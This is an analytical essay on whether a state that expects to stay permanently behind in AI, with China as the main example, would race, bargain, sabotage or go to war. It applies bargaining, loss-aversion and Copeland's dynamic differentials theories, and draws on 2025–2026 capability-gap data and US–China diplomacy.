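# What a great power would do if it expected permanent AI inferiority: rationalist and loss-aversion predictions compared

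## What a state that expects to stay behind in AI has to decide

A permanent AI lag is a gap in AI capability that a country's leaders believe they can never close. That country is the lagging state, and the rival it expects to stay ahead is the leading state. The definition depends on belief because leaders act on what they expect, even though the gap may later close or turn out smaller than they feared.

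The usual argument for permanence is that leads in AI compound. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe how a slight US lead in building more capable systems could grow into a much larger one, and eventually into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way indefinitely across every form of power. They think it far from clear that AI can deliver this, because the leading state would first have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to below a disastrous level. But a rival government might fear the outcome enough to try to prevent it anyway, and might even risk nuclear war to do so. Writers on the subject mostly treat the United States as the leading state and China as the lagging one, though the reasoning applies to any pair of great powers.

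Leaders who expect a permanent lag have roughly five courses open to them:

- They can accept the lag and try to make up for it elsewhere, through allies, conventional arms or economic renewal.
- They can race harder. Patell and Guest warn that a government desperate to keep pace may build and deploy AI recklessly.
- They can bargain, seeking limits on the leading state's programme, a share of what it yields, or guarantees about its use. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay written against proposals that great powers should threaten each other's AI projects, argues for mutual restraint and assurance instead.
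- They can sabotage the programme, by cyberattack or other covert means.
- They can go to war.

A government can combine several of these, for instance by negotiating while it races. "Strike" here means any forcible attempt to stop the leading state's AI programme, whether by sabotage or war.

### Preventive war and preemption

Jack Levy's survey of the concept, *Preventive War* (2011), limits the term to military force used to prevent a loss of relative power. By that definition, covert action, rearmament and alliances are alternatives to preventive war, even when leaders adopt them for the same reason.

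Preemption is a response to an attack that leaders believe is imminent, meant to gain the advantage of striking first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares it to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would also like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can trust the other not to try. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, distinguishes preemption from prevention with two Israeli examples. The 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields was preemptive, while the bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor in the early 1980s was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb yet and Israel wanted to stop it from getting one.

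Which side fires first is not a reliable guide to a state's motive for war. On Levy's reading, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed. A state can also have both motives at once, which Levy considers particularly destabilising.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish preventive war from pre-emptive war. Delaney warns in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Such a war would be preventive if the lagging state expected no attack in the meantime but feared its position after the leading state succeeded.

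### What strengthens the preventive motive

Levy argued in 1987 that the strength of the motive for preventive war depends on four expectations: how fast the state's military power is declining relative to its rival's, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how good its chances are of winning one now with acceptable losses. He said the leaders' attitude to risk, the military's influence and the government's security at home also matter.

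Levy's 2011 restatement gives the reasons. A larger shift in power lets the rival demand more later, which increases the incentive to fight now. A shift that leaders expect to last is more dangerous than one they expect to pass. Levy attributes Britain's appeasement of Germany in the mid-1930s largely to the belief that Germany's advantage would be temporary. A fast shift leaves leaders less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement, and if they cannot tell how large the rival's final advantage will be, they may infer it from the pace of change. The incentive to fight is stronger still if they expect the rival to exploit its new position, perhaps because the two countries already have a territorial dispute.

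The state has to weigh all this against what it would lose by fighting now. Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war "is like suicide for fear of death". For a limited strike on a single programme, Levy asks whether the target will hit back, whether the strike will set the programme back, and how soon the target can rebuild. If it can rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. In AI, the speed of rebuilding depends partly on whether a country that has lost data centres still has the people, designs and money to replace them.

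Weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones because they have little chance of winning, though Japan in 1941 is the best-known exception. A state that is behind in AI may still have an army and nuclear forces that match the leading state's. While it does, its leaders may see a chance of winning that they don't expect to have later.

Levy presented most of these claims as separate hypotheses that still needed testing. He also noted in 2011 that nobody had established whether leaders most fear a rival's military growth, its economic growth or a technological breakthrough. That gap matters for AI because the expected shift in power begins with a technology whose military value is in doubt.

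### Why some bargain should beat war

War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want. Some division of what existed before the war would usually have left both sides better off than fighting did (Powell 2006, *War as a Commitment Problem*).

In Fearon's example, two states dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Any split that leaves both with more than $30, such as $31 and $69, is better for both than fighting.

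The same arithmetic works in general. Let the stake be worth 1, let p be the probability that state A wins, and let cA and cB be the two sides' costs of war. If both states judge a gamble by its average result, both prefer peace when A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. As long as it lies entirely between 0 and 1, its width is cA + cB, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. In the example, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

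Fearon's proof assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently, and that they can divide the stake finely enough. Disagreement about the odds can keep them from seeing the range. If each side is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much.

Fearon also assumes that leaders do not like to gamble with defeat, so they would take a sure half of the stake over an even chance of all or nothing. He compares leaders who prefer the gamble to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many, though he thinks Hitler may have been one. Powell argues that because fighting is costly, there are agreements both sides would prefer to war, even if leaders like risk or the stake cannot be divided. He thinks the difficulty is getting states to keep those agreements.

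Anyone who predicts that the lagging state will strike the leading state's AI programme therefore has to explain why the two states' leaders fail to make or keep a deal that would suit both better.

### Survival, promises and losses

Dale Copeland's dynamic differentials theory, set out in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), concerns strong states that fear deep and inevitable decline. According to Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of graduate students' notes whose archivist does not vouch for their accuracy, the leaders of such a state choose the policy that gives it the highest expected probability of survival. Their options range from accommodation, through doing nothing and deterrence, to starting a crisis or a war. The more severe the decline they expect if they do nothing drastic, the more risk of an unintended major war they will accept. They will take hard measures only if those measures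 offer some prospect of stopping the decline.

In commitment-problem models, a deal can fail even if neither side is mistaken or malicious. The leading state might offer generous terms today, but nothing will force it to honour them once it is stronger, and the lagging state knows this. A state in relative decline may then attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because, in Fearon's account, it fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger". Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a teaching summary, describes the choice as one between a war on good terms today, with heavy losses, and a peace on bad terms tomorrow, with smaller losses. AI makes the leading state's promises harder to believe because, as Patell and Guest observe, a penalty that looks heavy now might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and more powerful.

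Loss-aversion accounts begin with how leaders see their own position. People judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point, often the status quo, and a loss weighs more with them than a gain of the same size. In the experiments Levy cites, most people chose a certain gain over a gamble that was worth more on average, but gambled to avoid a certain loss even when the gamble lost more on average. The averages typically differed by 20 to 30 per cent. Levy infers that preventive war may appeal to leaders of declining states more than a comparison of expected losses would suggest, though he presents this as a possible influence on decisions, not a rule of state behaviour. If he is right, the taste for gambling that Fearon thought rare among leaders may be common among those who believe they are losing.

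### Certainty, depth and the reference point

Every prediction about the lagging state depends on at least one of three things, and usually on more: how sure its leaders are that the lag will arrive and last, how much they would lose by it, and what position they measure the loss from. So none of these theories implies that a state will attack just because it is behind in AI.

Certainty, written q, is the probability leaders assign to their state falling behind in AI and staying behind. Patell and Guest list several beliefs that would lower it. A rival government may question whether AI can confer a decisive advantage, or whether the United States is on course to get one. It may also expect to catch up later or to find a strategic advantage outside AI. Analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette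 and colleagues at the low end.

Depth, written d, is how much bargaining power or security the lagging state would lose if the lag arrived. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, covers the extreme case. Its first premise is that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or that China ceases to be a great power. The paper gives reasons for and against this premise, which matters because d would be much smaller if China lost only some export markets. Depth also depends on what the leading state would do with its advantage. Leaders who doubt that the United States would use its advantage to threaten their country's survival expect to lose less, even if they are sure that the lag will come.

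If the lagging state waits, its expected loss is q times d. If that loss is small, leaders who care about survival have safer choices than war. In a commitment-problem model, a small expected shift in power gives the lagging state too little reason to accept the losses of fighting, so a peaceful settlement can hold even though nobody can enforce it.

The leaders' reference point can change their decision even if q and d stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lagging state's position is worth 100 today and its leaders are certain that a permanent lag would reduce it to 60. A strike is equally likely to preserve the full 100 or leave them with nothing. Waiting loses 40 and striking loses 50 on average, so leaders who compare only expected losses will wait. Leaders who measure from 100 see a choice between a certain loss of 40 and a gamble that might spare them any loss. The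 gamble's expected loss is 25 per cent larger, which is within the range where most people in the experiments still gambled. But leaders who already regard 60 as normal see an equal chance of gaining 40 or losing 60, so they have every reason not to strike the leading state's programme.

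## Describing the lag: certainty, depth, speed and reference point

To apply any of these theories to China and the United States, an analyst has to settle four things: how certain Chinese leaders are of a lasting lag (q), how much they think they would lose from it (d), how fast they expect it to arrive, and what position they would measure the loss from. All four are facts about what Chinese leaders believe. Measurements of AI systems are useful evidence, but leaders may be unaware of them or distrust them.

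Certainty is easier to estimate in two parts: the chance that the United States is ahead when AI begins to decide the balance of power, and the chance that such a lead would last. If Chinese leaders put these at 90 and 30 per cent, to take invented figures, q is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. Measurements of today's gap help in estimating the first chance but are little help with the second.

### How far behind Chinese AI is

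Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other estimates are close to this. In June 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released an open model, GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. Zhipu claimed more, placing its model's coding ability between that of two Anthropic models released after GPT-5.2. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*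 (2026).

China looks closer when the gap is expressed as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top US and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) gave Stanford's figure for the American lead in March 2026 as 2.7 per cent, and quoted its finding that the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Epoch's index does not support that finding. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated a gap of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the figure in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was about 3 per cent.

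A small percentage and a lag of several months can describe the same gap. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on the index since January. GPT-5.2 scores about 152, so 8 points is roughly 5 per cent of its score. Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress.

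Epoch's own figure for the same gap was four months. Part of the difference probably arises because scores jump whenever a company releases a model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that matching the trailing model to the nearest leading model above or below it makes the estimated gap too long or too short. The blogger prefers to fit smooth lines through both sets of scores.

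A comparison of open and closed models is also not a comparison of countries. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most of China's AI companies publish their best models openly. But a strong closed Chinese model or a strong open American one would make the results of the two comparisons differ.

Capability scores also leave out cost. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, describes a test in which seven models built a website for the same fictitious coffee shop. Most of them got everything working, so the test can't show which is most capable. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did the job for $11.91, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, though a budget model from OpenAI cost only $4.35. These costs help explain why firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models, and how China might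 profit from AI without owning the best system.

Press reports on China's AI progress became less favourable during the autumn of 2026. In mid-September ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still described China as closing the gap. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores from another composite index, produced by the company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, a shortfall of 28 per cent. Seven weeks earlier, China Daily had reported a shortfall of 3 per cent. The two figures probably come from different tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models did worse. Tom's Hardware said the lag might grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and American companies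 were making their models harder to copy.

The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Chinese companies also rent capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which a count of the chips inside each country would miss, but that source is shrinking. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

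Even so, a 16-to-one advantage in chips has coincided with a lead of only about half a year in models. One reason may be that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more computing power, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. So an analyst should not treat the chip ratio as a forecast of the gap in models.

None of these figures covers companies' unreleased models or how well either country's armed forces use AI. People can also disagree about who is winning based on the same figures. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large an American lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans keep seeing China as about to overtake them, although evaluations consistently put its models behind. In Qian's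 view, they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. Chinese officials could make the same mistakes about the United States, in which case q would be higher than the measurements warrant.

### Whether a lead would last

The argument that a lead in AI would compound rests on AI taking over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and describes it without endorsing it. On this view, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress no longer depends on the abilities of human experts. AI might also ease chip shortages by designing better chips and speeding up their production. The first country to reach this stage would pull away from its rivals. It could then develop weapons they could not resist, and use or threaten to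 use them to shut down every other AI programme.

A lead of months might matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the United States automates its AI research seven months before China does, and that automation makes research ten times as fast (an invented figure). In those seven months the United States makes 70 months' worth of progress at the old rate. China is still seven months behind by the calendar, but the gap in capability is ten times as large as before. If China could copy the automated system after one month, the gap would be about ten months' worth of progress. The dominance doctrine therefore depends both on how much AI speeds up research and on how quickly rivals can copy the result.

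Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of such a cycle may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do so much AI engineering. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The experts' combined estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach that level by 2047, though Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. Opinions about an event that nobody has seen are weak evidence that it will happen, but they show that a Chinese leader who feared a runaway American lead could find plenty of experts to support the fear.

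Those who doubt that a lead would last can point to how China has kept up so far. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in a rival's slipstream. The companies train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. They can also pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip, and spies can steal unpublished work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

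But American companies control much of that help. ChinaTalk reckons that if they held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Anthropic has already strengthened its defences against distillation, and Tom's Hardware reports that American companies are also hiding more of their models' reasoning. A country that had automated its AI research would have good reason to keep the resulting systems to itself. Espionage would then matter more than distillation, and some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite believe spies could make any advantage short-lived.

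A lead in AI might also take a long time to become a lead in power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a brilliant weapon design still has to pass through factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. In the same volume, Karl Mueller assumes that countries will need more than a few years to absorb artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that outperforms people at a broad range of complex tasks and can improve itself. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s. He suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach it first because they expect to put it to better use.

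Copying and slow adoption are good reasons to doubt that today's lag is permanent. They don't refute the dominance doctrine, because automated research could in principle widen a gap faster than rivals could copy or catch up. There is also little evidence of which argument Chinese leaders find more convincing. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), the analyst Paul Triolo is certain that officials in Beijing know the claim that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, but thinks it unlikely that they have worked through its implications. An analyst should therefore give q a range and be suspicious of any prediction that holds only at the top of that range.

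### What China could lose

The depth of the lag depends mainly on whether AI could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks this very unlikely. With nuclear weapons, a country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A rival that grew much richer through AI, or fielded swarms of AI-controlled drones, would still find a nuclear-armed country dangerous to invade.

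Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can therefore win even if it is weaker on the battlefield. To escape this situation, a country with AGI would need to either disarm its rival in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

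A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work in an operation that nobody could test in advance. If the operation had 1,000 independent and essential steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Those numbers are invented, and Fearon allows that some minor failures might not matter. But he doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success, and the defender can always reduce them by using decoys or hiding weapons in the oceans. A cyberattack on the systems that control a country's nuclear forces might work for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored control.

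Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is harder still. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of objects the defender has to track. Even if AI solved missile defence, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or release them near its ports in undersea drones. Weapons can be smuggled deep into a hostile country, as Ukraine showed with the drones it used to attack Russian airfields.

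If Fearon is right, the United States could not use a lead in AI to conquer China or to dictate to it on matters of survival. China could still lose a good deal:

- It could lose a contest over disputed territory such as Taiwan. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory of this kind, or prevent its seizure, at least until the other side adapts.
- It could lose its economic rank. Fearon denies that wealth lets a country conquer a nuclear power, but being much poorer than a rival is a loss in itself.
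- Its government could lose political control. Mueller lists tools for manipulating a rival's political system among the powers that enthusiasts expect of AGI. Fearon thinks AI propaganda is more likely to spread distrust and division than to put a whole population under anyone's control. For a one-party government, distrust and division might be threatening enough.

Fearon's argument narrows the premise of near-total disempowerment that IAPS examined. He gives strong reasons to think American forces could not bring down the Chinese Communist Party by invasion, but those reasons do less to rule out economic eclipse or unrest at home.

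The usual reply to Fearon is that leaders act on what they fear, whether or not the danger is real. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to deterrence than the actual rate of progress. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make a government quick to use force in a crisis.

That is fair, since d is also a belief. But a government worried about its deterrent has a safer remedy than war. It can add mobile launchers and decoys, and disconnect the computers that control its nuclear weapons from outside networks. Fearon expects governments to respond this way because they have done so before, though he warns that the resulting arms race would bring its own dangers. He also points out that if we may assume AI has any power we can imagine, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere at once. So an analyst who sets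 d close to total loss should name the capability that Chinese leaders fear and explain why they would expect their countermeasures to fail.

### How fast the lag would arrive

Countermeasures take time, so speed should be measured by comparing how soon the lag would arrive with how long China would need to respond. If the lag took decades to arrive, China could build submarines and its own chip industry, and its leaders could change course as they learned whether the forecasts were right. If it arrived within months, they would have to rely on the weapons, cyber units and diplomats they already had, and decide how to use them while the evidence was still poor.

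A single date for the lag can mislead, because different losses would arrive at different speeds. Automated research might design a new weapon in months, but factories might need years to build it, and China could use those years to prepare. A software advantage would arrive faster. Fearon's main worry about conventional forces is that one side might suddenly become able to block every cyberattack while disabling the other side's command systems. Economic decline would probably be slower than either. An analyst should therefore estimate separately when each loss would arrive, and compare that with the time China would need to counter it.

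In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be more stable, because the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI and governments may miscalculate. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that companies and governments neglect safety and security when they hurry. Kreps's argument works only if governments can see how far their rivals have got, and Mueller expects outsiders to find that hard. The worst combination for China would be a fast American programme that it could not observe. A lag that grew slowly would give China's leaders time to get used to a lower position, which could change their reference point.

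### How to find the reference point

Leaders might measure a loss from China's current position, from a future position they have promised to reach, or from a lag they have already accepted. Speeches, plans and budgets contain evidence of each.

| Reference point | Speeches | Plans | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present position | Leaders talk about protecting or recovering what China already has, such as access to chips | Targets preserve China's current rank or replace foreign suppliers | Money goes to stockpiles and substitutes for lost imports |
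| Promised future position | Leaders talk about parity or leadership as something China is due to achieve | Targets have dates, and officials treat delay as failure | Spending on the most advanced models rises as the gap grows |
| Accepted lag | Leaders treat the American lead as settled and stress other strengths | Targets move towards adoption, low cost or other technologies | Money moves from building the best models to using existing ones |

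An analyst can apply the table in five steps:

1. Collect documents that date from before the decision under study. Anyone who infers the reference point from the decision itself, for instance by assuming that leaders who gambled must have felt they were losing, will find that loss aversion explains everything.
2. Separate what leaders tell party officials and the public from what they tell foreigners. A government may want to sound confident to a rival, or injured, whatever it believes.
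3. Mark each passage that compares China's position with another one, and note which. Leave out passages that make no comparison.
4. Check the words against the money. A promise to lead the world means less if the budget for it is falling.
5. Have a second person code the same documents independently. Where the two disagree, or where only one or two passages make a comparison, record the case as uncodable.

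The hardest case to classify is the strategy Mueller describes, in which China lets the United States go first and follows quickly. China's budget might look like that of a country that has accepted the lag, with heavy spending on applications, but its leaders would regard second place as temporary and might still expect to come out ahead. To distinguish this strategy from acceptance, a coder needs to know whether the leaders expect to stay behind.

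### Coding Chinese statements of 2025 and 2026

China's conduct in 2025 is consistent with more than one reference point. Triolo reports that Beijing responded to American chip controls by banning exports of critical minerals. Leaders might do that to recover access they had lost, which would suggest that their reference point is the present position, or to clear the way to a lead they had promised, which would suggest that it is the promised lead. In February 2025 China also presented a new network of AI safety organisations at a summit in Paris. That is evidence of interest in AI safety, but not of where China's leaders think their country stands in AI.

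The talks of autumn 2026 are nearly as hard to code. In September, Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations, in exchanges that China Daily called candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

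The name of the dialogue is weak evidence that Beijing now expects superintelligence, because the claim that both leaders had agreed on the term came from the White House, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and Chinese governments expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, Global Times reported. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's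 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These statements concern dangers the two countries share and don't compare China's position with another, so under the third step a coder should leave them out.

The dispute over chips is more useful. Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the American rules of 16 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. In the same article, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". A government that objects to losing access it had a week earlier is measuring from its present position, at least on chips. This is only weak evidence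 about AI as a whole, partly because the ministries were also bargaining. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted that a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, so both sides had reason to look firm.

China Daily's October article on the narrowing gap suggests that the reference point is a promised future position, because it compares Chinese models with American ones and treats every percentage point gained as progress. But China Daily is a state newspaper written in English for foreigners, and its account may not match what Xi hears in private.

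None of these statements describes the American lead as settled. If Chinese leaders believe their newspapers' reports of a record-low gap, they do not expect a permanent AI lag, and q is low. Rendall and colleagues, writing in the same month, saw no sign yet that China was determined to race to superintelligence, which is also hard to reconcile with a government that expects to lose everything unless it gets there first. China is therefore a hypothetical lagging state for now, though the tighter chip controls introduced in November give its leaders a reason to revise their expectations.

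Summit statements are too short and too diplomatic to establish China's reference point. The AI targets in its five-year plan, its spending on chips and advanced models, and Xi's speeches to party audiences are better evidence. A coder who has only the summit statements should work out each theory's prediction twice, once from China's present position and once from parity with the United States.

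## What dynamic differentials theory predicts

Dale Copeland's theory concerns major wars and the crises that could lead to them. Wei Zongyou (韦宗友, 2002) explains in *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读*, a Chinese review of Copeland's book, that in a major war every great power takes part, the fighting reaches the highest intensity, and one or more great powers could well cease to exist. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Vietnam War don't meet this definition. A strike on a few American data centres wouldn't meet it either, unless it grew into a much larger conflict.

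Dynamic differentials theory holds that declining states, not rising ones, start major wars. In *The Origins of Major War*, Copeland criticises an older view that a rising challenger attacks once it has nearly caught up with the leading power. He objects that the challenger could get what it wants more easily and with smaller losses by waiting. A declining state's chances, by contrast, get worse with time.

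In AI, the side that expects to fall behind therefore has the motive for war. If the American lead is growing, the United States gains by keeping the peace. But if American leaders believed China was about to overtake them, as Qian says Americans often believe, they would have the motive. Both governments could have it at once, since each acts on its own beliefs.

Copeland tests the theory on 13 cases, from ancient Greece to the Cuban missile crisis, and concludes that the state that feared decline brought on the conflict. But all 13 are wars, crises or the start of the Cold War, so an analyst can't learn from them how often a great power has declined peacefully. In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), Benjamin Fordham similarly criticizes a later book of Copeland's for leaving out peaceful relationships, such as the one between Britain and the United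 States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96.

### How a declining state chooses

Copeland assumes that leaders are rational, want security above all, and cannot be sure what other states will want in the future. By Wikisum's account, their choice then depends on six things. For an AI lag, these become six questions:

- How strong are the lagging state's armed forces now, compared with its rival's?
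- How far would the state fall if it took no strong action?
- How likely is that fall?
- Could hard-line policies prevent it?
- How much would those policies raise the risk of a major war that nobody intended?
- How likely is the rival to attack later if it keeps rising?

Two of these questions concern whether decline is inevitable. A state might be almost certain to fall behind if it does nothing, but able to avoid this if it acts.

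Once the leaders have weighed all six, they choose whichever policy, from accommodation to war, gives the highest expected probability of survival. Copeland's list of policies does not include racing or sabotage. Racing resembles the arms build-up that often accompanies deterrence, while sabotage is closer to starting a crisis, because it invites retaliation that could escalate. Both reasonably count as hard-line policies, meaning measures short of war that make war more likely.

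A rule that counts only survival leaves out much of what China could lose. Under it, becoming far poorer than the United States would matter only if that eventually endangered China's existence as an independent state. The fall of the Communist Party is harder to classify. Copeland's theory is about the security of the state, but the Party's leaders may see no difference between the state's survival and the Party's. An analyst has to decide which kind of survival the leaders have in mind before estimating how likely they think it is.

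### What kind of power AI would take away

Copeland distinguishes three kinds of power. Military power is the strength of a state's armed forces. Economic power is its total output. Potential power is everything the state could eventually turn into output, which Wei lists as population, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land.

A state can be ahead in one kind of power and behind in another. Copeland argues that German leaders thought their army was superior after 1904 but saw Russia industrialising fast and knew that it had more potential power. Germany could add army divisions within a few years but could not match Russia's population and territory. Germany's decline therefore looked deep and inevitable while it was still strong enough to fight. Copeland explains Germany's war of 1939 similarly, though Wei, who admires the book, doubts that everyone will accept either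 account.

A military setback is less dangerous when the state's economic base is sound. If a rival does well in an arms race or gains allies, a state may fall behind for a few years and then recover. Copeland calls such swings power oscillations. According to Wei, they tend to produce tougher policies or a crisis, but seldom a war. Wei also says that states in deep decline generally start preventive wars. Copeland claims only that a major war becomes more probable when leaders see their decline as deep and inevitable.

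The theory's prediction therefore depends on whether AI would cut China's potential power or only leave it with worse weapons. If the American lead meant better drones and cyber tools that China could copy in a few years, it would be an oscillation in power, and the theory would predict an arms build-up and perhaps a crisis.

The prediction changes if AI can do most of the work that now requires educated people. China's large population would then add less to its potential power, and its shortage of computing power would matter more. China might be in a position like Germany's, with strong armed forces but declining potential power. But if Karl Mueller is right that China's leaders expect to make better use of AI than the Americans, having weaker AI models need not reduce China's potential power.

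The way Chinese leaders discuss the AI lag would be better evidence on this question than benchmark scores, which can't settle it. Leaders might treat the lag mainly as a problem of weapons or as a threat to China's whole economy.

### Whether the lagging state could fight a major war

Copeland's theory usually concerns dominant states, meaning those with the strongest armed forces. A state that is behind in AI may also rank second militarily. Whether the theory applies to such a state depends on polarity, the number of great powers in the system.

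When there are several great powers (multipolarity), an attacker has to expect the others to resist, separately or together. Copeland therefore expects a declining state to start a major war only if it is much stronger than any other single power. When there are only two great powers (bipolarity), no third state is strong enough to change the result, so a declining state can attack when it is roughly equal to its rival, and "sometimes even if it is second-ranked".

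The theory therefore covers a second-ranked laggard only in a bipolar world, and little evidence supports that part of it. Copeland cites three bipolar wars, between Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. He describes the two sides in each as essentially equal, and all three wars took place long before nuclear weapons.

It's also unclear whether today's world is bipolar. China and the United States are far ahead of everyone else in AI, but Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and the United States has rich allies. Copeland's work isn't much help in counting the great powers. Fordham complains that the later book never defines a great power, and that it treats China as one in the Opium War but not in the Korean War.

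If the world is multipolar, the theory predicts that China won't start a major war however badly it falls behind in AI, because it would need marked military superiority and doesn't have it. If the world is bipolar, such a war is possible as long as China's forces come close enough to matching America's. An analyst who is unsure how many great powers there are should report both predictions. The multipolar prediction doesn't rule out racing or sabotage, but Copeland expects the need for marked superiority to also apply to crises that carry a serious risk of major war.

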